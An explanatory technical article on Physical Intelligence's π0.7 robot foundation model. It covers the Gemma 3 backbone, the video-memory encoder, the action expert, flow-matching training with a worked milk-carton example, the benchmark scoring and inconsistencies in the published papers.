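# The architecture of π0.7, Physical Intelligence's robot model

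## What π0.7 is and what a robot foundation model does

π0.7 is an artificial neural network that controls robots. It comes from the company Physical Intelligence. A web post of 16 April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), introduced the model, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the technical paper that came with it, set out the design. The company classes it as a robot foundation model. A foundation model is a large network that its developers train on broad, varied data so that it can serve many purposes; the language models behind chatbots are the familiar case. On its homepage Physical Intelligence states the goal as one model that can control any robot to do any task. For π0.7 the company claims something more modest, the first signs of "compositional generalization": the model recombines skills from separate tasks to do one that nobody trained it on, such as working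 an unfamiliar kitchen appliance.

Suppose someone tells a robot to clean up a kitchen, and the next step is to open the fridge. A helper network, the high-level policy, uses the camera images and the overall task to generate the next instruction as text, "open the fridge door". A second helper, the world model, uses that instruction and the current camera images to generate pictures of how the scene should look once the door is open. The text and pictures then go to π0.7 itself, which has two parts. The backbone, a large network that Google first trained on images and text, processes them together with the camera images. The action expert, a smaller network, uses the backbone's internal results to produce the commands that move the arm. Both helpers are optional, because a person can supply the instructions and π0.7 can run without the pictures.

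### Parameters, tokens and attention

Training a network means setting its adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, expresses the error as a single number, and calculates how fast that error would change as each parameter changes. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples. When two networks work together, the gradient normally passes from the second back into the first. Ai and colleagues block it between the action expert and the backbone, so errors in the predicted motion change only the action expert's parameters.

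Both parts of π0.7 are transformers, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers representing a piece of text, a patch of an image, the robot's joint positions or, in the action expert, one future command. The network revises these numbers layer by layer through attention, which computes how relevant the tokens are to one another and mixes information between them accordingly.

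π0.7 limits which tokens can use information from which others. Tokens from the camera images can use information from each other in both directions, so the model can combine a patch that shows the fridge handle with one that shows the gripper. Each text token can use only what comes before it. The action expert's 50 tokens can use information from each other and from the backbone, so the fortieth command can depend on both the tenth command and the position of the handle.

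### Between the chatbot and the programmed arm

A vision-language model (VLM) can describe where the fridge handle is in a photograph of the kitchen, but it cannot move anything. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further on robot recordings so that it also outputs actions.

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the idea to two Google models from 2023. PaLM-E, a VLM with 12 billion parameters, generated English commands like "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model on the robot turned them into motion. The team behind its successor, RT-2, removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to control the robot directly. For each camera image, RT-2 output a string of eight numbers that encoded a target position for the gripper, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, then the model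 received a new image and repeated the process. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, was one of five roboticists who then left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence.

A chatbot that calls robot functions is on PaLM-E's side of this divide, but is less flexible. It can output a call such as "open the door of the fridge", but an engineer must already have written the function behind it. If that function does not allow for an oddly shaped handle or a sticking door, the chatbot cannot adjust the grip. Timing is another obstacle. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on the company's models, points out that an arm needs smooth commands at a high rate while objects slip and new images arrive, and cannot wait for a model to write out each motor command slowly.

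π0.7 has not done away with the two-level arrangement altogether. Its high-level policy generates English for another model to carry out, much as PaLM-E did. What has changed is the model at the receiving end, which is now a VLA with a VLM's grasp of words and images, so the instructions need not come from a short fixed list.

The other extreme is a controller that an engineer programs for one task. Such a program could store the position of a particular fridge's handle and the arc along which its door swings. It would work reliably as long as nobody moved the fridge. π0.7 has no such routine, and anything it can do with a fridge comes from its parameters. It relies on conventional control only at the lowest level. The model outputs target positions for the joints, or target poses for the gripper that a standard geometric calculation converts into joint positions. A PD controller, a simple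 formula that pushes each joint towards its target and damps the motion, then drives the arm.

### The learning problem

VLAs are usually trained on teleoperation data. A person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs the camera images, joint positions and commands. Imitation learning then trains a network to reproduce the logged commands from the logged images. Collecting this data is slow. Lee reports that for RT-2, Google's staff teleoperated 13 robots over 17 months to record more than 130,000 task demonstrations.

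In slightly condensed notation, the objective that Ai and colleagues give is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(A_t \mid O_t, C_t)\big]$$

Here $O_t$ contains the recent observations, which are the camera images and joint positions from time $t-T$ to the present moment $t$. $A_t$ contains the commands that come next, from $a_t$ to $a_{t+H}$, and $C_t$ is the prompt, which covers everything the model receives besides its observations. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the field's word for a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The objective is to find the parameters that give the highest probability, on average, to the commands that followed in the recordings. One training example might consist of a moment when the gripper hovers in front of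 the fridge handle, the prompt "open the fridge door", and the commands the operator sent next. π0.7's training only approximates this objective, because flow matching, the method that trains the action expert, optimizes an approximate lower bound on it.

The model predicts 50 commands at once, called an action chunk. How much time a chunk covers depends on the control rate, the number of commands a robot receives per second. Most of the robots in the paper run at 50 commands per second, so a chunk lasts one second. A pair of UR5e industrial arms runs at 20, so a chunk lasts two and a half seconds. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk. Chunks make it feasible for a large network to control a fast arm, because the robot can keep moving while the network computes. In its slowest configuration, π0.7 takes 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk,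 and in that time a robot running at 50 commands per second carries out six commands.

The UR5e pair and the other machines differ in embodiment, which means a particular robot body with its arms, grippers, cameras and control rate. Ai and colleagues run one model on mobile robots with two arms, stationary robots with two light arms, a single-arm system and the UR5e pair, whose arms are much longer and heavier. The same fridge door requires different joint movements from each robot, so a motion copied from one body would often fail on another.

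Most of what is new in π0.7 concerns the prompt, $C_t$. In earlier VLAs the prompt was usually a short instruction. One recording might show an operator opening a fridge door cleanly, while another shows the gripper slipping off the same handle twice. If both carry the prompt "open the fridge door", the training objective rewards the model for making both kinds of motion likely, so developers have tended to throw the poor recordings away. Ai and colleagues keep them and add labels for speed, quality and mistakes to the prompt, along with more detailed text and pictures of the goal. The two recordings then have different prompts, and when the robot runs, its operators request the good kind of motion. Ai and colleagues describe their contribution as a method for using more varied data, more than as a new architecture.

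### Counting the parameters

The paper gives 4 billion parameters for the backbone, 860 million for the action expert and about 5 billion in total. The backbone starts from Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open vision-language models. Gemma's 4 billion parameters include a vision encoder of about 400 million, which converts images into tokens. Press coverage tends to simplify this. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, for example, describes Gemma 3 4B as a language model with four billion parameters. That description could lead readers to count the encoder twice, or to miss that π0.7 began its robot training with a working visual system.

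The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind breaks the figure down in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Adding the action expert gives the following sum:

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B: vision encoder | 417 million |
| Gemma 3 4B: embeddings (the table that turns text tokens into numbers) | 675 million |
| Gemma 3 4B: all other parameters | 3,209 million |
| Action expert | 860 million |
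| Sum | 5,161 million |

The rounded figures add up to 4.86 billion. Either way, the total is about 5 billion, even with small additions such as the layer that converts joint positions into tokens.

The helper models add to the parameter count. The world model has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, although Ai and colleagues call it lightweight. The high-level policy is another Gemma 3 4B network. A robot that uses every component therefore depends on more than 20 billion parameters.

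### What is open and what is closed

Physical Intelligence has published the design of π0.7 but not its weights, the parameter values learned in training that are needed to run the model. It has released the weights of earlier models. In February 2025 it released the code and weights of π0, its first general model, and reported that 1 to 20 hours of a user's own robot data had been enough in its experiments to adapt the model to a variety of tasks (Physical Intelligence, 2025). It released π0.5 in September 2025. Both are in its public code repository, *openpi*, along with a variant named π0-FAST. Running them requires a graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory, which many hobbyists own, but retraining all the weights requires more than 70 gigabytes.

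*pi0.5 base*, a third party's conversion of the π0.5 weights, lists only the π0 and π0.5 families among the files in the company's public store. *OpenPIE-0.6*, an independent reimplementation of π0.6, describes the original as closed and its weights as unreleased. The April announcement of π0.7 gives an email address for prospective partners but no download, and none of the company's posts up to October 2026 announces a release of the weights. Outside researchers can therefore read about the design, but they cannot run the model to repeat the company's experiments.

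Since October there has been another possible route to the company's newer models. In a post of 24 February, Physical Intelligence (2026) complained that app developers could call an existing language model over the internet, while robot builders had nothing comparable. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes such a service, which the company opened in beta on 13 October. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, start further training on computers that the company manages, and then run the resulting model over the network. One early user, the robot maker Almond, got its two-armed robot to deburr spacers, parts that go into the robot itself, after four days of work with the service.

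Users must apply for access, and the company had published no prices by 24 October, when the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost published its report *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*. An engineer quoted in the report objected to the upload requirement because recordings and failure cases are often a robotics firm's most valuable property. Some early users also had trouble with their network connections.

These customers may or may not be using π0.7. In presenting the service, Physical Intelligence refers to its "latest models" and names only π0 and π0.5, as examples of models that are already open. π0.7 was the newest model the company had announced by then, so it is the obvious guess. But the company also says it can update the models behind the service rapidly, so even if customers are using π0.7, they might not be for long.

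## How images, memory and text enter the Gemma 3 backbone

π0.7's backbone can receive up to 27 images when the model computes an action chunk. A robot has up to four cameras, with one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one facing backward. Each camera supplies up to six frames, taken one second apart. The world model can add three subgoal images, one for every view except the rear. Ai and colleagues resize all of these images to 448 by 448 pixels. The rest of the input is the text prompt and the robot's joint positions.

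### From pixels to tokens

The images first pass through the vision encoder from Gemma 3 4B, a vision transformer (ViT), which is a transformer that works on small square patches of an image. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network that Google trained to match images with their captions. The Gemma team tuned it on data from visual assistant tasks, then kept its parameters fixed while training the rest of Gemma 3.

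Gemma 3's encoder takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, and the model condenses each one into 256 tokens. π0.7's images have a quarter as many pixels, and Ai and colleagues do not state how many tokens each becomes. It would be 64 if they kept Gemma's ratio of pixels to tokens, or 256 if they kept its fixed count.

Small images lose detail. The Gemma team reports that even at 896 pixels, squeezing a large or oblong picture into a fixed square can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. Gemma addresses this by cutting the picture into crops and encoding each one separately, which multiplies the number of tokens. Ai and colleagues mention no such step. The wrist cameras probably make up for some of the loss because they are close to what the gripper is about to grasp.

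The image tokens then enter Gemma's main transformer, which also processes the text. Five of every six layers are local, where a token can use information only from a span of 1,024 tokens. The sixth is global and covers the whole input. The Gemma team chose this pattern to save memory on documents of up to 128,000 tokens, but a robot's input is far shorter. Four camera views and three subgoals come to 448 tokens at 64 tokens per image, so the limit would hardly matter. At 256 tokens per image, they come to 1,792, and a local layer could not directly connect the first camera view with the last subgoal. Ai and colleagues describe the attention among camera views as global, but they do not say whether they altered Gemma's local layers.

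### Compressing the last few seconds

Up to 24 of the 27 images are camera frames, and most of those are from the past. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a robot needs past frames with a test in which robots had to open a fridge with no visible sign of which side the hinge was on. A policy that receives only the present image may pull at the wrong edge, fail, and pull at the same edge again because the closed door looks the same as before. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of π0.6, one with memory and one without, on the same recordings of people correcting the robot's mistakes. The version with memory was much better at switching sides after a failed pull. The robot had to open the door within four grasps to succeed, which ruled out endless random attempts.

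Most robot policies have no memory. Torne (2026) gives two reasons in the conference talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*. A long history makes a network slower to train and run, and it can make the policy perform worse. One known cause of the worse performance is causal confusion. In recordings, the next movement usually resembles the last one, so a network can lower its training error by copying past motion and paying too little attention to the scene.

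π0.7 uses the video encoder from MEM, which deals with the problem of speed. It works on each camera's frames as follows:

1. The encoder cuts every frame into patches, just as Gemma's encoder does with a single image.
2. In most layers, each patch exchanges information only with other patches of the same frame.
3. In every fourth layer, a patch also takes in information from the same position in earlier frames. The patch at the fridge handle now can draw on that patch one second ago, two seconds ago and so on, but never on later frames.
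4. In its upper layers, the encoder discards the tokens of all past frames. Only the current frame's tokens continue to the main transformer.

Because of the last step, information from earlier images reaches the rest of the network only through the current frame's tokens. Training therefore pushes the encoder to put anything useful from the past into those tokens before that step.

The encoder also needs to distinguish a patch from one second ago from the same patch five seconds ago. It therefore adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each patch, depending on the frame's time:

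$$\hat{z}_{p,t} = z_{p,t} + e(t), \qquad e(0) = 0$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the vector for patch $p$ at time $t$, and $e(t)$ is built from sine waves and leaves the current frame, at $t = 0$, unchanged. Attention across time reuses the encoder's existing parameters for attention within an image, so the design adds no trainable parameters and, before robot training begins, treats a single image exactly as Gemma's encoder would. This also suits the subgoal images, which go through the same encoder without history.

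As printed, one formula in the MEM appendix does not match this description, because it lets a patch use every patch of every frame, including those at other positions. The main text and the stated amount of computation both match the version above, which needs less computation, so the formula probably contains an error.

Separating attention over space from attention over time reduces computation inside the encoder. With $n$ patches per frame and $K$ frames, attention among all patches of all frames requires on the order of $n^2K^2$ comparisons per layer, while separated attention requires on the order of $Kn^2 + nK^2$. If patches are 14 pixels wide, a common size, each frame has 1,024 of them. For six frames, full attention would then take about 37.7 million comparisons per layer and separated attention about 6.3 million, of which only about 37,000 link frames across time.

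In the main transformer, the saving comes from having fewer tokens. The number of tokens per image is unpublished, so the table uses both plausible values.

| Input to the main transformer | At 64 tokens per image | At 256 tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cameras, 6 frames each, all frames kept | 1,536 | 6,144 |
| 4 cameras, 6 frames each, after compression | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 subgoal images | 192 | 768 |

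In either case, the number of camera tokens falls by a factor of six, and the number of comparisons among them by a factor of 36. Adding frames does not increase the number of image tokens the main transformer receives, but the encoder still has to process each extra frame, so memory adds some delay. In MEM, Torne and colleagues trained on six frames, including the current one, covering the last five seconds. They then fine-tuned the model for particular tasks with up to 18 frames, covering up to 54 seconds.

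Torne and colleagues compared the video encoder with simpler kinds of memory, all built on π0.6. One, which averaged the past frames into a single token, did reasonably well at counting scoops of coffee but had trouble with the past positions of several mugs. Another kept only the history of the robot's joint positions, which doesn't record where a person put an object. Only the video encoder performed well on every kind of memory they tested. It did noticeably worse when they introduced it only during fine-tuning, so the network seems to need broad training in using the past.

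They also found that π0.6 with memory matched the ordinary π0.6 on tasks that require no memory, such as folding shirts and building boxes. This result is some evidence against causal confusion, and they credit it to the variety of the training data. Ai and colleagues add another possible safeguard in training π0.7. They remove all the history frames from an example with a probability of 0.3, and do the same with the rear view where there is one. Without the history frames, the model has no past motion to copy and must predict the commands from the present. This procedure, known as dropout, also lets one set of parameters serve robots with and without a rear camera, and lets operators switch off the history to save time. Ai and colleagues do not test how much either probability matters.

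### Images for seconds, notes for minutes

Five seconds of images cannot tell a robot whether it washed a plate ten minutes ago. MEM has a separate mechanism for this, a running note in plain language. It splits the control problem between two policies:

$$\pi(a_{t:t+H}, l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_{t-T:t}, m_t, g) \approx \pi_{LL}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t}, l_{t+1}, g)\; \pi_{HL}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g)$$

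For a task $g$, the high-level policy $\pi_{HL}$ takes the current observation and the existing note $m_t$, and generates the next subtask instruction $l_{t+1}$ and a new note. The low-level policy $\pi_{LL}$ produces the motion from the instruction and the recent frames. It needs only the short history $K$, although the task may have been running for the much longer time $T$.

For example, after the robot puts away a plate and picks up a bowl, the new note covers both actions. Once the robot has put three bowls of different colors into the same cabinet, the note may record only that three bowls are there. To get training examples, Torne and colleagues gave an existing language model the list of subtasks from a recording, each marked as a success or failure, and had it summarize what still mattered for the rest of the task. They then trained the high-level policy to produce such summaries.

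They tested the whole system on fetching the ingredients and cookware for a recipe and on cleaning a kitchen, tasks that required up to 15 minutes of memory. Removing either kind of memory hurt performance. Without the images, the robot could get stuck wiping the same surface because it had no record of how long it had been wiping. The notes recorded which steps were finished and which doors the robot had opened and still had to close.

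A plain list of all earlier instructions worked significantly worse than the summaries. People who demonstrate a task rarely need several attempts at a step, so an instruction like "pick up bowl" usually appears only once per demonstration in the training data. A robot that keeps missing the bowl builds up a list that repeats the same instruction, which is unlike the training data. A summary avoids this because it can stay the same until the robot has the bowl.

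π0.7 takes the video encoder from MEM, but the notes are not among the parts of its prompt. If they are used at all, they must be in the high-level policy. Ai and colleagues describe that policy as using the history of past subtask instructions, and do not mention a summary. On that description it resembles the plain list that did worse in MEM, though they may have dealt with the repetition in some other way.

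### Text and joint positions

The text of the prompt enters the model as it would in a chatbot. Gemma's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. It splits numbers into single digits, so the number in "Speed: 8000" takes four tokens. Gemma's embedding table has 675 million parameters, which works out to a list of roughly 2,600 numbers for each token. Every other input to the main transformer has to match this format.

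A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs only 14 numbers to describe its joint positions at each moment. π0.6 wrote these out as text, which takes at least one token per value, so six moments of history would take at least 84 tokens. π0.7 follows MEM and uses a linear projection, which multiplies the 14 values by a learned matrix to get a single token of the length the backbone expects. The same history then takes six tokens. For this robot, the matrix has only about 36,000 parameters. When training removes the history frames, it also hides the matching joint positions, so the model cannot recover the past motion from them.

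π0 also used a linear projection for the joint positions, but it sent the result to the action expert. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain that they wanted to protect the backbone from kinds of input that it had not met in its original training. In π0.7 the joint positions go into the backbone, where they can combine with the images and text before the action expert uses them.

### Which tokens can use which

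With subgoal images included, the main text of the π0.7 paper gives these limits on which tokens can draw on which others, known as the attention mask:

| Tokens | Can use information from |
|---|---|
| Camera images | All camera images, in both directions |
| Subgoal images | All subgoal images, in both directions, and all camera images |
| Text | The images before it and earlier text, but no later text |

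The camera tokens cannot attend to the prompt, so the backbone processes a view of the kitchen the same way whether the instruction is to open the fridge or wipe the counter. The instruction affects the later tokens and the action expert, which can attend to all of these tokens. In π0, by contrast, the image and instruction tokens formed one block and could all attend to one another.

The paper gives two different positions for the subgoal images. In its sample prompt they come directly after the camera images, and in its description of the architecture the text follows them. But according to a caption in the appendix, they form a block "after the text prompt".

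The order of the subgoal images and text affects what the model can compute. If the subgoals come first, the text tokens can draw on them, so the model can interpret "open the fridge door" using a picture of the open door. If the text comes first, the image tokens can draw on the instruction, which can help the model pick out what matters in the picture. The action expert has access to both in either case, so the effect on the robot may be small. Anyone rebuilding π0.7 would have to choose an order or test both.

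### The memory tests

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on four tasks from the MEM study without fine-tuning it for any of them. They compared it with versions of π0.6 with memory that Torne and colleagues had fine-tuned for the individual tasks, and report that π0.7 matched or outperformed these specialists on all four. Because π0.7 had seen these tasks in training, the results show that one general model can replace several specialists, but not that it can handle a new kind of memory task.

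The MEM study reports results without memory for two of the tasks. The ordinary π0.6 found the right drawer out of four 25% of the time and correctly decided whether to add another scoop of coffee 50% of the time, the same rates as guessing. These figures do not apply to the π0.7 tests, because the scoring changed.

| Task | Scoring by Torne and colleagues | Scoring by Ai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
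| Swap three mugs under a coffee machine | One point for each mug that has its turn, with no repeats | 4 points: two for placing the second and third mugs, two for removing the first and second |
| Find an object that a person hid in a drawer | Success only if the robot opens no wrong drawer | 4 points: right drawer at the first try, object picked up, object on the table, drawer closed |
| Scoop coffee beans into a grinder | Success only with exactly two scoops and the lid back on | 5 points: grinder opened, scoop grasped, first scoop, second scoop, lid closed |
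| Clean a window | Success only if the robot completes every step and wipes the whole window | 5 points: cleaner sprayed, towel fetched, door wiped dry, towel thrown away, no drops left |

The newer scoring gives more credit for handling objects and less for memory. A robot that opened drawers at random until it found the object, but did everything else perfectly, would always earn three of the four points and would earn the fourth a quarter of the time, for an average of 81%. Under the MEM scoring, the same robot would succeed in 25% of trials. In the coffee task, the list of points has no deduction for a third scoop, although the instructions ask for exactly two. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of memory unless the points for the memory steps are reported separately.

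The comparison with the specialists can still be fair if both were scored the same way, but Ai and colleagues do not say whether they reran the specialists. Another problem is that the MEM study used only ten trials per task and policy. For a robot that succeeds 70% of the time, the measured success rate would then have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so policies described as "similar" could differ considerably in their true success rates.

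It is also unclear how π0.7 remembers for long enough. Its training used at most six frames at one-second intervals, and swapping three mugs surely takes longer than that. The MEM specialists could have up to 54 seconds of history. Ai and colleagues do not report testing π0.7 with a longer history than it had in training, but they may have used one, or the list of past instructions may have helped. The scene can also preserve information. Once the arm is moving towards the correct drawer, its position shows which drawer the model chose, even after the person's hand has dropped out of the history. A test that made the robot wait 20 seconds before moving would help to separate these explanations.

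### What web training contributes

Google trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens of text and images before Physical Intelligence added robot data. The argument for starting from such a model is that it already connects words like "fridge" and "handle" with how these things look, so it has to learn only the movements from robot recordings. Ai and colleagues do not test this for π0.7. The company's closest experiment, from 2024, was on π0, which started from PaliGemma, an older Google VLM.

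Black and colleagues compared π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, with π0-small, a 470-million-parameter model that did not start from a VLM. They fine-tuned π0 to follow instructions and tested both models on clearing a table, setting a table and bagging groceries, with ten trials per task. The robots received many short commands in each trial, around 30 for clearing the table. π0 followed them significantly more accurately than π0-small. π0 also did better on the whole task when a human expert supplied the intermediate commands, but π0-small did not improve overall.

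This result is hard to interpret because π0 is seven times as large as the comparison model. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of size from that of web training. They made the comparison model small because a large model without a VLM's starting parameters tends to overfit, memorizing the robot recordings and doing poorly in new situations. They also changed parts of its architecture to suit training without a VLM.

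π0-small had some web training as well. Its image encoder was pre-trained, and it processed commands with DistilBERT, a small existing language model. What it lacked was a large network that had already learned to process images and text together. The experiment therefore says little about a robot model with no web training whatsoever, which would presumably do worse still.

In the same paper, a large web-trained backbone was not enough to control the robots well when the part that generated the motion was unsuitable. Black and colleagues also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that, unlike π0-small, starts from a VLM, on their full set of robot data. It did worse than π0-small on five tasks, including folding shirts and taking toast out of a toaster. They attribute this mainly to its inability to predict action chunks.

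## How the action expert turns noise into robot motion

The action expert in π0.7 is a transformer with 860 million parameters that generates the robot's motion. It processes 50 tokens, one for each command in the action chunk. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, each command consists of 14 numbers, so a chunk contains 700. The chunk starts as random noise, and the expert turns it into commands for the robot over five steps.

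### A second set of weights

Black and colleagues introduced the action expert in π0. They describe π0 as a single transformer with two sets of weights, with a token's type determining which set processes it. In π0.7, the backbone's weights process images, text and joint positions, and the expert's weights process the 50 action tokens. The two sets exchange information only through attention.

In an attention layer, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can use. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer mixes in. For action token $i$, the result is

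$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i\,[K_B;K_A]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_B;V_A]$$

Here $q_i$ is the token's query and $d$ is the query's length. $K_B$ and $V_B$ are the keys and values of the backbone's tokens, and $K_A$ and $V_A$ are those of the 50 action tokens. The softmax function turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. A single operation can therefore combine information from the image patch that shows the fridge handle with information from the other 49 commands.

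The action tokens can attend to each other in both directions. They cannot attend to the FAST tokens, a text-like encoding of the same commands that is present only in training, because those tokens would reveal the commands the action expert is learning to produce.

The name "expert" comes from mixture-of-experts models, where a small learned network called a router usually picks the experts for each token, so two words in the same sentence may go to different experts. π0.7 needs no router because a token's type determines which expert processes it. Black and colleagues report that separate weights for robot data worked better than one shared set, but they give no figures for this comparison.

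The action expert has a full stack of layers and can use the backbone's intermediate results, whereas an output layer would convert only the final result into commands, in one multiplication. But the action expert could not run as a separate policy. It has no vision encoder and no access to the text, so anything it uses about the kitchen or the instruction must come from the backbone. It receives long lists of numbers for every image patch and word, which can convey the position of a handle far more precisely than the English command that the motion model received in the arrangement with PaLM-E.

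Ai and colleagues do not publish the expert's layer sizes. Tensor Auto's *Source code for opentau.policies.pi07.gemma3_with_expert* (2026), an outside attempt to rebuild the model, pairs each of Gemma's 34 layers with an expert layer half as wide. For each pair, the program joins the keys and values from both layers into one sequence, runs attention over it, and passes each layer's share of the result back through that layer's own weights. These sizes cannot exactly match π0.7's, because with Gemma's usual layer structure they give about 936 million parameters, which is too many even before adding the parts that process the time variable described below.

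### Why predicting the average fails

Suppose an arm has to reach a mug behind a milk carton. In half of the recordings the operator passes the carton on the left, and in the other half on the right. Reduce the motion to one number, with −1 for left, +1 for right and the carton at 0. A network that learns by least squares outputs a single number $y$, and its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(y+1)^2+\tfrac12(y-1)^2 = y^2+1$$

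The error is smallest at $y=0$, which sends the arm into the carton. Passing on either side would raise the error from 1 to 2, even though both sides are correct.

Each cluster of likely answers is called a mode, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal. To get around the carton, the model has to pick one mode. Flow matching does this by sampling from the distribution of recorded motions instead of predicting its average.

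### Learning a direction

One training example works as follows:

1. The training program takes a recorded action chunk $A$, together with its observations and prompt.
2. It draws a chunk of pure noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, with every number coming from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. It picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two chunks: $A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$. At $\tau=0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded motion. This "time" has nothing to do with the robot's clock.
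4. The action expert receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the backbone's activations. It outputs a velocity, which specifies how the mixture should change as $\tau$ increases.
5. The program compares this velocity with the correct one and adjusts the expert's parameters.

The correct velocity is the derivative of the mixture with respect to $\tau$:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\big[\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon\big]=A-\epsilon$$

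For any one pair of noise and motion, the velocity is constant, so the path from one to the other is a straight line. The loss is the squared error

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^{\tau},\tau,O,C)-(A-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the expert's output, $O$ the observations and $C$ the prompt.

When the robot runs, there is no recorded motion to aim for. The program draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocities in small steps of size $\delta$, a procedure known as Euler's method:

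$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},\tau,O,C)$$

With five steps, $\delta$ is 0.2.

This loss is also a squared error, so the network still learns an average. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (Mei, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a given mixture and time, the best possible output is the mean of $A-\epsilon$ over all the pairs that could have produced that mixture. At $\tau=0$ the mixture contains no information about the motion, so the velocity points at the average of all recorded motions. As $\tau$ grows, more of the motion shows through the noise. A mixture that lies well to the left probably came from a recording that passed on the left, so the average then covers mostly such recordings.

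### The milk carton in five steps

For the carton, the best possible velocity has an exact formula. Let $x$ be the current value of the mixture. Bayes' rule gives the odds that $x$ came from a pass on the right, and from those odds the expected motion is $\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. Since $\epsilon=(x-\tau A)/(1-\tau)$, the quantity $A-\epsilon$ equals $(A-x)/(1-\tau)$. The velocity is therefore

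$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)-x}{1-\tau}$$

Starting from a noise value of 0.5, five steps of 0.2 go like this:

| τ | x before the step | Expected motion | Velocity | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.124 | −0.345 | 0.331 |
| 0.4 | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.035 | 0.338 |
| 0.6 | 0.338 | 0.853 | 1.288 | 0.596 |
| 0.8 | 0.596 | 1.000 | 2.022 | 1.000 |

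For the first two steps, the value moves towards the carton, because both sides are still plausible. Around the middle it almost stands still. The small lean to the right then determines the side, and the sample ends at +1. A start at −0.5 would give the same values with opposite signs and end at −1. Random starts are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the model passes on each side about half the time, as the operators did.

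The number of steps matters a great deal here. The last step always jumps to the expected motion, so a single step from pure noise would give 0 every time, exactly like least squares. The formula also yields the share of samples that end somewhere between −0.9 and 0.9, well short of either recorded motion:

| Steps | Samples ending between −0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
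| 10 | 0.03% |

Choosing between two opposite, equally likely motions is about as hard as the problem gets. When the images and prompt leave only one sensible motion, a few steps should be enough.

Reproducing actions in the same proportions as the recordings is a drawback when some recordings are bad. Mei and colleagues tested a mixture of good and bad recordings by fine-tuning π0.5 on 200 expert demonstrations and 100 of the robot's own attempts for each of five simulated tasks. When spraying fruit trees, the model succeeded 0% of the time after training on all the recordings and 14% after training on only the successful ones. When cooking hot dogs, it did better with all the recordings, 65% against 46%, presumably because the failed attempts contained useful stretches. π0.7 uses labels for quality and mistakes to separate good recordings from bad.

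Ai and colleagues describe the danger a little differently, warning that naive training would average the modes of a varied dataset. A perfect flow-matching model would not average them, but a real one might. *MOSS* (2026), which proposes a way to control the modes directly, notes that modes can still become entangled or collapse while such a policy generates a motion.

### A reversed sign in the papers

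Anyone who rebuilds the method from the company's papers may run into a contradiction. At least one version of the π0 paper (Black and colleagues) gives the target as $\epsilon-A$ but integrates forwards from $\tau=0$ to $\tau=1$. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does the same. This cannot work as written, because adding $\epsilon-A$ to the starting noise $\epsilon$ gives $2\epsilon-A$ instead of the motion $A$.

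The likely source is the company's code. According to *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a set of Chinese notes on the public code, the program runs time in the other direction, from noise at $t=1$ to the finished motion at $t=0$. Its target is $\epsilon-A$ and its step size is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the program is correct. *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024) explains that work on diffusion, a closely related method, usually puts the noise at $t=1$, while work on flow matching puts it at $t=0$. The papers appear to combine the mixture from one convention with the target from the other. With noise at $t=0$, the target has to be $A-\epsilon$.

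### Which noise levels to practice

The training program also has to decide how often to pick each value of $\tau$. The original flow-matching papers picked all values equally often. For π0, Black and colleagues favored the noisy end, using the distribution

$$p(\tau)=\text{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{s-\tau}{s};\,1.5,\,1\right),\qquad s=0.999$$

About 65% of the training examples then have $\tau$ below 0.5.

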